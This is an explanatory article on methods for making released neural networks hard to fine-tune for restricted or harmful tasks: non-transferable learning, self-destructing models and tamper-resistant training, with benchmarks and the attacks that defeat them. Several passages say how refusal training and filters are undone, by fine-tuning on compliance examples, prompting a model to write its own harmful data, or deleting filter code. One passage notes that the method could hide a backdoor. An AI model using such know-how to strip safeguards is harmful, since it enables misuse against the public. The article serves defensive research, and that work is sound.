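# Non-transferable learning, self-destructing models and model immunization as precursors of tamper-resistant training

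## Fine-tuning and the problem of released weights

Non-transferable learning, self-destructing models and model immunization are ways of training a neural network so that it works badly on certain tasks, or is expensive to retrain for them, but stays useful for its intended purpose. Researchers have developed them since 2021, some to stop customers from using a model outside their licence and others to stop strangers from adapting a public model for harmful purposes. In 2024, researchers applied closely related training to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, under the name of tamper resistance. All of this work responds to the fact that adapting a finished model to a new task costs far less than building one.

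### How a network learns

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer before it. The network's weights are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them using a large number of examples. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first layers of a network trained on images usually detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

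Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures error and grows as the network's outputs move away from the right answers. The standard procedure is gradient descent. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change as each weight increases, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient.

A network with one weight can illustrate this. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w*, and an input of 2 should produce 6. With squared error, the loss is (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 1, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. If the learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of a step) is 0.1, the first step moves *w* to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. The second step moves *w* to 2.92 and the loss falls below 0.03. Training a language model adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way. Even with one weight, the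 number of steps needed depends on the starting point, since a network that began at 2.6 would need one step fewer, and on the learning rate, which whoever runs the training chooses.

Much of what follows is easier to understand if a network is divided into two parts. The lower part, the feature extractor, turns an input into an internal representation, a list of numbers that represents what the network has detected. The final layer uses that list to produce the answer, such as a category. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls the two parts Φ and Ω, so the whole network computes Ω(Φ(*x*)) for an input *x*. Most of what takes extensive training to learn is in Φ.

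### Why fine-tuning is cheap

Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge and varied body of text or images produces a general model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller dataset for a particular job. Transfer learning is the general name for carrying knowledge from one task to another.

A birdwatching club might want a program to recognise the forty species on its local marsh. If it started from random weights, the club would need an enormous collection of photographs, because the network would have to learn to detect edges, textures and animal shapes before it could tell a reed warbler from a sedge warbler. Instead, the club can download a model pre-trained on general photographs. It replaces the final layer, which classifies things like sofas and lorries, with a new one that has forty outputs, and trains on perhaps a few dozen labelled pictures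 of each species. The feature extractor can already detect most of the visual features the club needs, so one ordinary computer may be enough for the training.

The gap between the cost of developing a model and the cost of fine-tuning it is much wider for leading systems. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and they cite a report that fine-tuning the large language model DeepSeek-V3 cost about $10,000.

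The club, like anyone who fine-tunes a model, has several decisions to make. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) sort them into three groups: which layers to copy and which to restart from random values, which weights to update, and how to run the optimization (the update rule, the learning rate, the number of examples per step, the number of steps). A popular way to save computation is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The model's developers can't know any of these choices in advance.

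### Who wants it to be expensive

Cheap adaptation is a commercial problem for a company that sells models. Wang and colleagues write that a good model can require careful design, a large amount of high-quality data, long training on professional hardware, and expert tuning, and they regard the result as intellectual property. Owners could already show that a copy was theirs by using a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights or in the model's behaviour. They could also encrypt the weights with a secret key to keep out people without it. But further training can erase a watermark, and a paying customer with the key can still run the model on any data. Wang and colleagues also wanted to control which data the model could be used on. In one of their examples, a company trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants to prevent teenagers from using it.

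The other worry is harm to third parties, because the birdwatchers' procedure can also adapt a model to harmful tasks. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, imagine a government adapting a public language model to identify dissidents, and a drug-discovery system being redirected towards neurotoxins. They also cite actual cases. Someone had fine-tuned the open language model GPT-J on posts from the forum 4chan, mostly toxic content and hate speech, and set it to post there. Others had fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce abusive pictures.

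Here, the defender is the party that prepares a model for release, the attacker is the party that later tries to adapt it, and the restricted task is the use that the defender wants to prevent. Defenders protecting a commercial interest and those worried about harm to the public want much the same technical result. Fine-tuning lets anyone obtain a capable model with less data and compute than training from scratch, and both kinds of defender want to remove that advantage for restricted tasks while keeping it for other tasks.

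Either approach can at most remove an attacker's head start. Deng and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds the protected model useless can always train a new one from scratch on data for the restricted task.

### Access through an interface and possession of the weights

A developer's control over its model depends on what it releases. Many companies never release the weights. They run the model on their own machines, and customers use it through a website or API. This lets the company screen inputs and outputs, keep records, close abusive accounts, or replace the model quickly.

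Some companies also sell fine-tuning without releasing the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the company does the training. The company can inspect the examples first, but *TamperBench* (2026), a suite of tests for safeguards under attack, notes that a customer can craft data that passes the company's checks and still makes the model behave harmfully.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. It need not be fully open source, since developers often withhold the training data and code. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor its use, and can change any weight.

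The first safeguard a released model loses is its filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or outputs. Stable Diffusion came with one that replaced offensive images with a blank picture, and Henderson and colleagues report that users could remove it by deleting a few lines of code. Such add-ons do not stop someone determined to get round them, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still see some value in them because they reduce accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users.

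Refusal training alters the model itself. Developers train the model on harmful requests until it reliably declines them. Gradient descent sets the weights that produce these refusals, and an attacker can use more gradient descent to undo them by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) observe that developers had borrowed these safeguards from models served through interfaces, where they hold up reasonably well against cleverly worded requests, and that a few fine-tuning steps defeat them. According to Tse and colleagues, the attacker does not have to collect the harmful examples, since the right prompts will get the safety-trained model to write them. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

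Casper and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even when a model withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The number of steps can therefore overstate how well the model is protected.

Licences bind only people who respect them, or whom the developer can identify and a court can reach. Tse and colleagues stress that a company can release a closed model at any time, but no one can undo the release because copies are already in circulation. Weights that a developer tries to keep private can also leak. Meta gave its Llama model only to applicants who had accepted its terms, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Henderson and colleagues concluded that developers should plan for an adversary obtaining the weights, and should make the weights themselves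 as harmless as possible before that happens.

### Training a good starting point

To defend against fine-tuning, a developer needs a way to influence, during its own training, what will happen when somebody else trains the model later. Meta-learning already offered one, since it trains a model for how well it will learn in future instead of how well it performs now. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), for the opposite purpose of making models easy to fine-tune.

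MAML treats a whole task as a single training example. Write θ for the current weights and *L*ᵢ for the loss on task *i*. In each round the algorithm draws a few tasks, and for each one it takes a trial step of gradient descent with step size α:

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇*L*ᵢ(θ)

It then measures the loss of the adapted weights θᵢ′ on fresh data from the same task. Finally it goes back to the original θ and adjusts it so as to reduce the total

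Σᵢ *L*ᵢ(θᵢ′).

The trial steps form the inner loop, and the algorithm discards their results after measuring them. The outer loop adjusts θ, and only this adjustment changes the weights that the developer keeps. Ordinary pre-training on the same tasks would minimise Σᵢ *L*ᵢ(θ), the loss before any adaptation. MAML's objective differs only in using θ′, the weights after adaptation. A starting point can therefore score poorly on every task before adaptation and still be excellent by MAML's measure, if one step on each task gives a low loss.

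Finn and colleagues illustrated this with sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and phase, and a small network had to learn the curve from a few points. Pre-training on all the waves together did not help much, because the same input calls for different outputs in different tasks. The MAML network could fit a new wave from five points, and could predict the other half of the range even when all the points lay in one half. It also kept improving over further gradient steps, although it had been trained only to perform well after one.

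MAML had a similar advantage on photographs. In the test, a model was given one example picture from each of five categories it had never seen and had to sort new pictures among them. Guessing scores 20% on this task. Ordinary fine-tuning of a pre-trained network reached 28.9%, and MAML reached 48.7%.

The outer loop has to compute how a change in θ will affect θᵢ′. This means differentiating through a step that itself contains a gradient, which requires second derivatives and adds computation. When Finn and colleagues left out the second-derivative terms, accuracy on the photographs barely changed, at 48.1%, and the network computation ran about a third faster. That is probably the more important result for anyone hoping to use the method on a model with billions of weights.

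Several defences published since 2022 keep the inner and outer loops but reverse the aim, so that the outer loop searches for weights that fine-tune poorly on a restricted task.

### Main works, 2021 to 2026

- June 2021: Wang and colleagues introduce non-transferable learning, which makes a model fail on data its owner has not authorized.
- November 2022: Henderson and colleagues propose self-destructing models, which raise the cost of adaptation to a harmful task.
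- November 2023: Zheng and Yeh, in *IMMA*, immunize text-to-image models by learning a poor starting point for malicious adaptation.
- 2024: Rosati and colleagues set out immunization conditions, which, in the account of *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), judge a defence against the attacker's training budget.
- April 2024: Deng and colleagues present non-fine-tunable learning for image classifiers and image generators.
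- May 2024: Rosati and colleagues, in *Representation Noising*, train a language model so that its internal representations of harmful text look random.
- August 2024: Tamirisa and colleagues apply tamper-resistant training to hazardous knowledge in open-weight language models.
- December 2024: Qi and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examine how tests can make such safeguards look more durable than they are.
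- February 2025: Hong, Xiang and Liu, in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, survey the non-transferable methods and test five of them against a common set of attacks.
- 2025: Zheng and colleagues define immunization through the condition number, a measure of how unevenly a loss function curves.
- February 2026: *TamperBench* brings many kinds of tampering attack on language models into one test suite.
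- November 2026: Nguyen, Le and colleagues, in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, extend the condition-number approach to large language models.
- November 2026: Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, find that existing immunization does not reliably protect released models.

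## Non-transferable learning: models that fail on unauthorized data

In 2021, Wang and colleagues introduced non-transferable learning (NTL), a method that trains a network to do well on one body of data and badly on others. Most research on how models handle unfamiliar data has tried to improve their performance, for example by helping a network that learned digits from computer-generated pictures read more handwritten ones.

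A domain is a body of data with a characteristic look. Handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers are different domains, although both contain the digits 0 to 9. The model's owner wants it to work on the source domain and fail on the target domain. A model is non-transferable from source to target if its accuracy is about what ordinary training would give on the source but close to guessing on the target, which for ten digits means about 10%.

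The definition of non-transferability applies to the model as the owner releases it. Deng and colleagues later treated non-transferability as a special case of non-fine-tunability, which requires the model to stay bad at the restricted task after an attacker has fine-tuned it. Non-transferability is the case where the attacker's fine-tuning changes none of the weights.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and keys

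Wang and colleagues saw NTL as an addition to existing protections such as watermarks and encryption. An owner can watermark a model's weights by storing a pattern in their least significant digits, which a matching decoder can read. An owner can also watermark the model's behaviour by training it to give a particular wrong label to any picture that carries a secret mark, and can later show that a suspect model does the same.

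To fingerprint a model, the owner finds inputs to which it responds unusually and checks whether a suspect model responds the same way. This requires no change to the original model.

Encryption schemes differ in where the key comes from and how much they encrypt. One derives the key from physical peculiarities of a particular device, so only someone who has that device can run the model. *Model Barrier* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that another saves time by encrypting only the most critical weights.

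Further training can erase a watermark because networks tend to lose old behaviour when they learn something new (catastrophic forgetting), and a watermark is a small piece of behaviour with little connection to the model's main task. Some watermarks are more durable. *CHIP* (2025) describes one that survived 100 further epochs (passes through the training data) when the attacker had 30% of the original data. The owner could also still read the signature with over 98% accuracy after the whole network was retrained on a different dataset. The case for NTL as a sturdier watermark is therefore weaker now than it was in 2021.

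### Two uses for one method

NTL can watermark a model or restrict its use, depending on what the owner chooses as source and target. Both uses rely on a patch, a faint regular pattern that the owner adds to an image. Wang and colleagues made their patch by raising the red value of every pixel in an even-numbered row or column, by 20 out of 255 for simple digit images and by 80 to 100 for more complicated ones.

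In ownership verification, the ordinary images are the source and the same images with the patch are the target. The owner checks a suspect model by running it on both. An unrelated model scores about the same on both, because the patch is too faint to hide the object, but a copy of the protected model fails on the patched images.

Applicability authorization reverses the roles by making the patched images the source and everything else, including the unpatched originals, the target. The model then works only on data from the right domain that carry the patch. Unlike encryption, this restriction still applies if a key leaks. Its protection depends on how hard the patch is to forge, a question Wang and colleagues left for later work.

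They also point out that a dishonest developer could misuse the technique to release a model with an undisclosed backdoor that makes it fail whenever a secret pattern appears.

### The training objective

In NTL, gradient descent reduces the loss

*L* = *L*_S − min(β, α · *L*_A · *L*_dis), where *L*_dis = min(β′, α′ · MMD).

The subscript S stands for the source domain and A for the auxiliary domain, the data on which the network is trained to fail. If the owner has samples of the target domain, those samples are used as the auxiliary data.

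Wang and colleagues measure *L*_S, the network's loss on the source data, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions *p* and *q* over the same categories, it is the sum of *p* · log(*p*/*q*), which is zero when the two are identical. Because a label puts all its probability on one category, the divergence, in the form that training software normally computes, reduces to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The loss is about 0.05 when the network gives the right digit a probability of 95%, and about 8 when that probability is 1 in 3,000.

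*L*_A is the same quantity for the auxiliary data. Because of the minus sign, gradient descent makes it larger.

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of points lie. Here the points are the representations that the feature extractor Φ produces for source images and for auxiliary images. For two representations *z* and *z*′, the expression exp(−‖*z* − *z*′‖²) equals 1 if they coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart, so it works as a similarity score. MMD combines three averages of this score:

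MMD = (average within the source set) + (average within the auxiliary set) − 2 × (average across the two sets).

If Φ maps both domains to the same region, the terms cancel and MMD is 0. If each domain forms a tight cluster far from the other, MMD is close to 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

Suppose that at some point in training *L*_S is 0.05, *L*_A is 8 and MMD is 1.5. Wang and colleagues set α and α′ to 0.1 and β and β′ to 1. The distance term *L*_dis is then α′ · MMD = 0.15, which is below the cap of 1. The product α · *L*_A · *L*_dis is 0.1 × 8 × 0.15 = 0.12, also below the cap, so the total loss is 0.05 − 0.12 = −0.07. Training still works with a negative loss because gradient descent depends only on how the loss changes with the weights.

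The formula multiplies *L*_A by *L*_dis, so neither term can lower *L* alone. If MMD were 0 in this example, *L* would stay at 0.05 however badly the network performed on the auxiliary data.

The caps β and β′ are there because the loss on the auxiliary data has no maximum. It keeps growing as the probability of the right answer approaches zero. Without a cap, training could keep lowering the total this way while the network got worse at its intended task. Once the second term reaches β, its gradient is zero and only *L*_S affects the weights.

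With the published settings, the caps should rarely apply. MMD as defined above cannot exceed 2, so α′ · MMD cannot exceed 0.2, and in the example *L*_A would have to reach about 67 before the outer cap applied. In practice, Wang and colleagues combined five similarity scores of different widths, which changes these figures somewhat.

### Why the representations have to move

Wang and colleagues considered a simpler objective, *L*_S − min(β, α · *L*_A), which would also produce wrong answers on the target. But training could satisfy it by changing only the classifier Ω, the part of the network that takes the representation as input. The feature extractor Φ would still turn target images into useful representations, so anyone with a few labelled target examples could repair the model by retraining Ω. They therefore added the distance term so that training would also change Φ.

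The theoretical argument for NTL uses mutual information, written *I*(*a*; *b*), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *x* be an image, *y* its label, *z* its representation and *n* the domain it comes from. According to the information bottleneck, a theory of learning, a good representation reveals as much as possible about the label and nothing about irrelevant factors such as the domain. NTL is instead designed to make *I*(*z*; *n*) large, so that the representation does reveal the domain.

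The network computes *z* from *x* alone, so *z* cannot reveal more about the label and the domain together than it reveals about the image:

*I*(*z*; *x*) ≥ *I*(*z*; *y*, *n*) = *I*(*z*; *n*) + *I*(*z*; *y* | *n*).

Rearranging gives *I*(*z*; *n*) ≤ *I*(*z*; *x*) − *I*(*z*; *y* | *n*). Worse predictions on the auxiliary data reduce the last term and so raise the upper bound on *I*(*z*; *n*), but this does not force *I*(*z*; *n*) itself to rise. The distance term is meant to do that, and Wang and colleagues prove that *I*(*z*; *n*) increases with MMD if the two sets are equally large and each is symmetrical about its centre. When they estimated *I*(*z*; *n*) during training on handwritten digits, it rose.

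This argument is incomplete because MMD measures how far apart the two domains are, not how the classes are arranged within each. A feature extractor could send every house number to a distant region and still keep the sevens apart from the threes. The representation would then still contain the information an attacker needs.

### Blocking data the owner has never seen

The version described so far is called target-specified NTL because the owner has samples of the data to block. Often the owner wants to block everything except the source but has only source data to train on. Source-only NTL handles this case by generating auxiliary data.

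It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator takes random noise and a label and produces an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones and to classify each image by category. After enough training, the generator produces passable imitations of the source data.

Wang and colleagues then freeze the discriminator and train the generator further to move its images away from the source. MMD measures the distance, with a fixed limit for each batch of images. A second term keeps the images recognisable, because a seven that no longer looks like a seven would be useless as auxiliary data. They repeat the process with more and more of the generator frozen so that the images move in different directions. Five distances and four directions give twenty varieties of altered data surrounding the source domain.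 Training then proceeds as in the target-specified version.

### Results before any attack

The main experiments used five sets of digit images: MNIST (handwritten digits), USPS (digits from envelopes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on varied backgrounds) and SYN-D (computer-generated digits). Wang and colleagues also used CIFAR10 and STL10, which each contain small photographs in ten categories, and VisDA, which covers twelve categories of object and has synthetic images for training and real ones for testing. All the networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and each experiment used 8,000 source images.

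Accuracy on the target domain fell as follows in some of the pairs that Wang and colleagues tested:

| Source → target | Ordinary training | Target-specified NTL | Source-only NTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 86.4% | 14.5% | 13.8% |
| MNIST-M → MNIST | 97.0% | 11.7% | 14.7% |
| SVHN → SYN-D | 55.1% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| SYN-D → MNIST | 60.4% | 10.7% | 39.2% |
| VisDA synthetic → real | 45.2% | 8.9% | 11.3% |

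Across all the digit pairs, target-specified NTL removed about 80% of the accuracy that an ordinary model would have had on the target. Accuracy on the source fell only slightly, from 98.9% to 97.9% on MNIST and by about two points on MNIST-M, the largest loss among the digit sets.

Source-only NTL did nearly as well in most cases, even though it used no target data in training. The exception in the table is SYN-D, where the model still classified 39.2% of the MNIST digits correctly, presumably because the generated data did not cover plain handwriting well.

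With STL10 as the source and CIFAR10 as the target, the target-specified model scored 85.4% on the source and 9.4% on the target. Hong and colleagues reran the method on the same two datasets for their 2025 survey. Their NTL model scored 83.9% on the source and 9.9% on the target, while an ordinary model scored 88.2% and 65.7%.

Applicability authorization also worked on the digit datasets. A model authorized for patched MNIST images classified 98.5% of them correctly and averaged 13.0% accuracy on all other data. The highest accuracy on unauthorized data came from the model authorized for patched MNIST-M, which correctly classified 42.7% of MNIST digits that carried the patch. Wang and colleagues thought this was low enough to discourage unlicensed users.

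For ownership verification, the protected CIFAR10 model scored 88.9% without the patch and 14.8% with it, while an ordinary model scored 89.2% and 81.7%. Wang and colleagues then tried six published methods of removing watermarks. Four retrain the network, here on 30% of the training data for 200 epochs. The fifth writes a new watermark over the old one, and the sixth deletes weights, here 70% of them. Across eight datasets, accuracy on patched images never rose above 16.3%. Deleting weights sometimes cut the model's normal accuracy badly, to 56.7% on SVHN, but did not remove the watermark.

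This is a fairly convincing test of a watermark. But none of the six methods trains the model on target data with the correct labels, which is the obvious way for an attacker to make it work on the target domain.

### What later versions changed

Other groups soon modified the method. Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, adapted it from images to text and removed the need for labels on the target data. They kept the MMD term and replaced the auxiliary loss with a domain classifier, a small extra network that learns to predict a text's domain from its representation. Training this classifier together with the feature extractor separates the domains more clearly.

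Zeng and Lu tested non-transferable training on sentence pairs with three possible labels, drawn from five genres, including travel writing, fiction and telephone conversations. An ordinary model trained on one genre scored between 71.6% and 80.4% on the others. After non-transferable training, scores on the other genres fell to between 32.6% and 40.0%, where guessing gives 33.3%, and accuracy on the source genre dropped by about one point on average. The model tended to give every pair from the other genres the same label, so it would appear to do very well if nearly all of those pairs had that label.

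Their theoretical justification has the same limitation as the earlier one. It relies on the established result that a model's error on the target domain is at most its error on the source domain, plus half the divergence between the domains, plus a constant. Pushing the domains apart raises this upper bound but does not guarantee that the error increases. In both papers, the support for the method comes from the experiments.

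Zeng and Lu also designed two ways to give authorized users access to the restricted data, imagining a service where only paying members may use the model on it. In one version, members put a secret sentence in front of their text. In the other, they run an extra module of 99,000 parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of the model. The module restored accuracy on the restricted genres to about the level of an unprotected model. Accuracy with the secret sentence was about seven points lower than with the module.

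*Model Barrier* argued that MMD ignores categories, and that this lowered the original method's accuracy on the source. Its replacement, CUTI-domain, separates an image's content from its style, such as texture, brightness and background. It builds an intermediate domain that combines content from the unauthorized data with style from the authorized data. Training alternates between making the network fail on this domain and making it fail on the target itself. This is meant to tighten the boundary, since the network has to reject images that resemble the source in style. On four collections of digit images, CUTI-domain lowered source accuracy by an average of 0.13 points, against 1.30 for NTL, and removed 85% of target accuracy, against 76%.

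Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Say No to Freeloader*, extended this work with CUPI-domain, which adds memory banks that store typical features of each category and update them during training. It also adds loss terms that separate the domains in style and content. The paper uses harder datasets, with 65 and 345 categories.

Ding, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Non-transferable Pruning*, changed the network itself. Pruning sets selected weights to zero, usually to make a model smaller and faster. Their method removes weights that matter for the target but not for the source, while adjusting the rest. They also addressed the gap in the MMD argument, noting that a model can do badly on the target because its features are indistinct or because it attaches the wrong labels to distinct features. In the second case, fine-tuning can correct the labels. They therefore added a term that pulls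 the different categories of target data together and spreads each one out until they overlap.

### Fine-tuning an NTL model

Deng and colleagues ran the test that the original experiments lacked. They took an image classifier trained on ImageNette, an easy ten-category subset of ImageNet, applied NTL to block CIFAR-10, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 images that the defender had not used. For comparison they fine-tuned the unprotected classifier and trained a new one from scratch. When they updated the whole network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 developed like this:

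| | Before | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | – | 49.1% | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Unprotected model | 9.3% | 42.8% | 78.5% | 84.8% |
| NTL model | 10.3% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 84.4% |

NTL delayed the attacker slightly. After one epoch the protected model had learned almost nothing, but after five it nearly matched the unprotected model and performed much better than the model trained from scratch. If the attacker replaced the final layer before fine-tuning, the NTL model reached 86.7%. Protection also reduced accuracy on the source task from 99.6% to 90.2%.

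The result for the final layer alone is more damaging to the theory. Wang and colleagues added the distance term so that retraining the classifier would not be enough to restore the model. But when Deng and colleagues trained only a new final layer and froze the rest, the NTL model reached 56.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the unprotected model 44.5%, so the protected feature extractor was more useful for this task than the original. One likely reason is that NTL training had itself used labelled CIFAR-10 images, and the feature extractor learned to distinguish them while learning to misclassify them.

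The test used NTL outside its intended setting. ImageNette and CIFAR-10 contain different categories, so even the unprotected model was at chance before fine-tuning, and NTL had no accuracy to reduce. *Patronus* (2025), which describes a defence for image generators, lists NTL among techniques that reduce a model's ability to learn from particular data, but Deng and colleagues' figures don't support that description. Their NTL model learned the blocked data as well as an unprotected one did, about an epoch later.

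### A common benchmark

Hong and colleagues tested the methods in their intended setting, where both domains have the same categories. Their benchmark, NTLBench, compares five methods on nine datasets and tests them against fifteen attacks. The methods are NTL, CUTI-domain, CUPI-domain, H-NTL and SOPHON. H-NTL trains the network to answer by style on the target domain and by content on the source domain. SOPHON, Deng and colleagues' defence, simulates fine-tuning during training.

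The benchmark showed problems even before the attacks. All five methods worked on digits and other simple collections. On Office-Home, which has 65 categories, the original NTL only reduced target accuracy from 36.9% to 32.4%. On DomainNet, which has 345, it ruined the model, cutting source accuracy from 45.6% to 7.6%. CUPI-domain, which its developers had reported to be effective on both collections, left source accuracy at 11.6% on Office-Home and 0.8% on DomainNet. Hong and colleagues shrank all the images and used one older network design, so the methods might do better in a different set-up. But owners can't have much confidence in a method that destroys the model unless the set-up is right.

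All the published attack results are for CIFAR and STL. The attacker has a tenth as much data as the defender used in training. Five of the attacks use source data, four use labelled target data, and six use unlabelled target data. The table gives the highest target accuracy each kind of attack achieved. An ordinary model scores 65.7% on the target without any attack.

| Method | Before attack | Source data | Labelled target data | Unlabelled target data |
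|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on source data hardly affected NTL, CUTI-domain or CUPI-domain, which agrees with the watermark tests of 2021. The high figures in that column all come from one specialised attack by Hong, Shen and Liu. *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (2024) had reported that this attack improved target performance by up to 72% using only 10% of the source data. In these tests, it brought four of the five methods to within six points of an ordinary model without using any target images.

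The low target accuracies after fine-tuning on labelled target data, 37.8% for NTL and 15.9% for CUTI-domain, probably reflect damage to the network rather than resistance, since accuracy on the source also collapsed in the same runs, to 23.9% and 13.3%. An attacker would notice this and try other settings. When Ding and colleagues varied the learning rate for fine-tuning a CUTI-domain model from MNIST to USPS, its accuracy on USPS ranged from 56% to 96%. Testing only one setting can therefore overstate a model's resistance.

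SOPHON did worst against labelled target data, although it is the only one of the five methods designed to resist such fine-tuning. It had also started badly, with 24.8% on the target and only 69.5% on the source. Hong and colleagues trained each method for at most 50 epochs, but they note elsewhere that SOPHON needs an extremely high number, so their version may be undertrained.

In the last column, the best method for adapting a model to new data without labels or access to the source data raised the NTL model from 9.9% to 52.8%. This result contradicts the original paper, in which Wang and colleagues expected NTL to defeat such methods.

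### Attempts to strengthen the barrier

One reply is that the tests assume too much. Hong and colleagues themselves call it a strong assumption that an attacker has labelled target data. An NTL model won't work for a customer who wants to run it on unauthorized data and has neither the skill nor the inclination to retrain it, which may be useful to a company enforcing a licence. It offers little protection against someone who is prepared to train, and the results with unlabelled data show that such an attacker doesn't need labels.

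A second reply is to repair the weakness that the 2024 attack exposed. NTL and CUTI-domain models tend to fail on source images that differ only slightly from their training images. According to Hong and colleagues, adding a term to the training loss can make the model treat such images like the originals, which improves its resistance to that attack. The added term does not address fine-tuning on target data.

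Pruning is the most serious attempt in this line of work to make the protection survive full fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues assume an attacker who has all the weights, some target data and enough computing power to retrain everything. They also propose a better measure of success. They fine-tune the protected model on target datasets of different sizes, train another network from scratch on the same data, and plot the accuracy of each against the amount of data. The score is the area between the two curves. A positive score means the released model gives the attacker a head start, and a negative one means the attacker would do better starting from random weights.

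On twenty pairs of digit collections, NTL scored between 0.16 and 1.64 and CUTI-domain between 0.68 and 2.12, so both always left the attacker a head start. Pruning scored negative in sixteen of the twenty pairs. It averaged −0.40 over these pairs, a little weaker than the −0.54 in the paper's abstract. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned from MNIST to USPS with different learning rates, the pruned model never exceeded 32% accuracy, whereas the NTL model reached 79%.

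Pruning resists fine-tuning better than NTL or CUTI-domain, at least on digits. It failed between the two most similar domains, SVHN and SYN-D, which both contain coloured digits, with scores of about 0.5 in each direction. It was also weaker on networks that had learned their features without labels, some of which still visibly separated the target categories after pruning.

The effect was much smaller on larger photographs. Ding and colleagues pruned a model trained on ImageNette to block ImageWoof, a subset of ImageNet made up of dog breeds. The pruned model still reached 43.7% accuracy on ImageWoof, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on it. When they instead pruned a model trained on ImageWoof to block ImageNette, it reached 68.7% on ImageNette, and its accuracy on ImageWoof fell from 64.8% to 58.6%. They add that the method is sensitive to its settings, particularly the cap on the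 target loss and the share of weights to remove. Hong and colleagues did not include the method in NTLBench, so nobody has compared it with the others under the same fifteen attacks.

A more recent proposal, *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026), brings back the secret key and builds the protection into a language model's pre-training. Early in training, the developer selects a small subset of the weights, concentrates the learning there, and keeps the list of selected weights, the mask, private. The released model works normally, but someone who fine-tunes it without the mask has to update all the weights. This does not match how the model was trained and makes fine-tuning unstable. In tests on language models, the method consistently reduced the gains from unauthorized fine-tuning. It hinders all fine-tuning without the mask, whether the task is permitted or restricted,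 so it controls who can adapt a model but, unlike NTL, does not limit the data they use.

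## Self-destructing models: raising the cost of adaptation to a harmful task

Non-transferable learning controls how a model performs at release. Peter Henderson, Eric Mitchell, Christopher Manning, Dan Jurafsky and Chelsea Finn wanted to control how well it performs after an attacker has retrained it. They presented an early version of the idea at a workshop in 2022 and the final paper at a conference on AI and ethics in 2023. Finn had helped to develop MAML, which trains models to adapt quickly to new tasks. The new method uses MAML's two loops to make a model harder to adapt to a harmful task.

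If a self-destructing model works as intended, someone who fine-tunes it for the harmful task gets about the same result as someone who starts from random weights. Despite the name, nothing in the model erases itself.

### Task blocking

Task blocking means training a model so that fine-tuning it for a harmful task takes so many resources that an attacker would rather start from scratch. The model should still be useful for the tasks its developer wants to support. A model trained this way is called a self-destructing model.

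To test task blocking, unlike non-transferability, a tester has to fine-tune the model on the harmful task as well as possible before measuring its accuracy. Accuracy before fine-tuning doesn't count, and often it can't be measured. For example, a general language model has no final layer for identifying dissidents, so the attacker has to add one and train it.

Henderson and colleagues describe the attacker as searching a set of adaptation procedures, written *F*, for the one that works best on the harmful task. One procedure might fine-tune the whole network for 500 steps at a low learning rate, and another might freeze the lower layers and train the rest for longer. An attacker with more resources can try more procedures, so the size of *F* roughly represents the attack budget. A model is blocked only relative to a particular *F*, so a procedure outside that set may still succeed.

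Task blocking complements refusal training, because it is meant to make the good behaviour that refusal training produces harder to undo.

### Measuring the attacker's head start

A pre-trained model can save an attacker data or computation, and Henderson and colleagues define a measure for each. The data measure, which they call few-shot performance improvement, compares the released model with a randomly initialized one when both train on the same small dataset:

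*E*ₙ(θ) = max *M*(*f*(θ, *D*ₙ)) − max *M*(*f*(θᵣ, *D*ₙ)), with each maximum taken over all procedures *f* in *F*.

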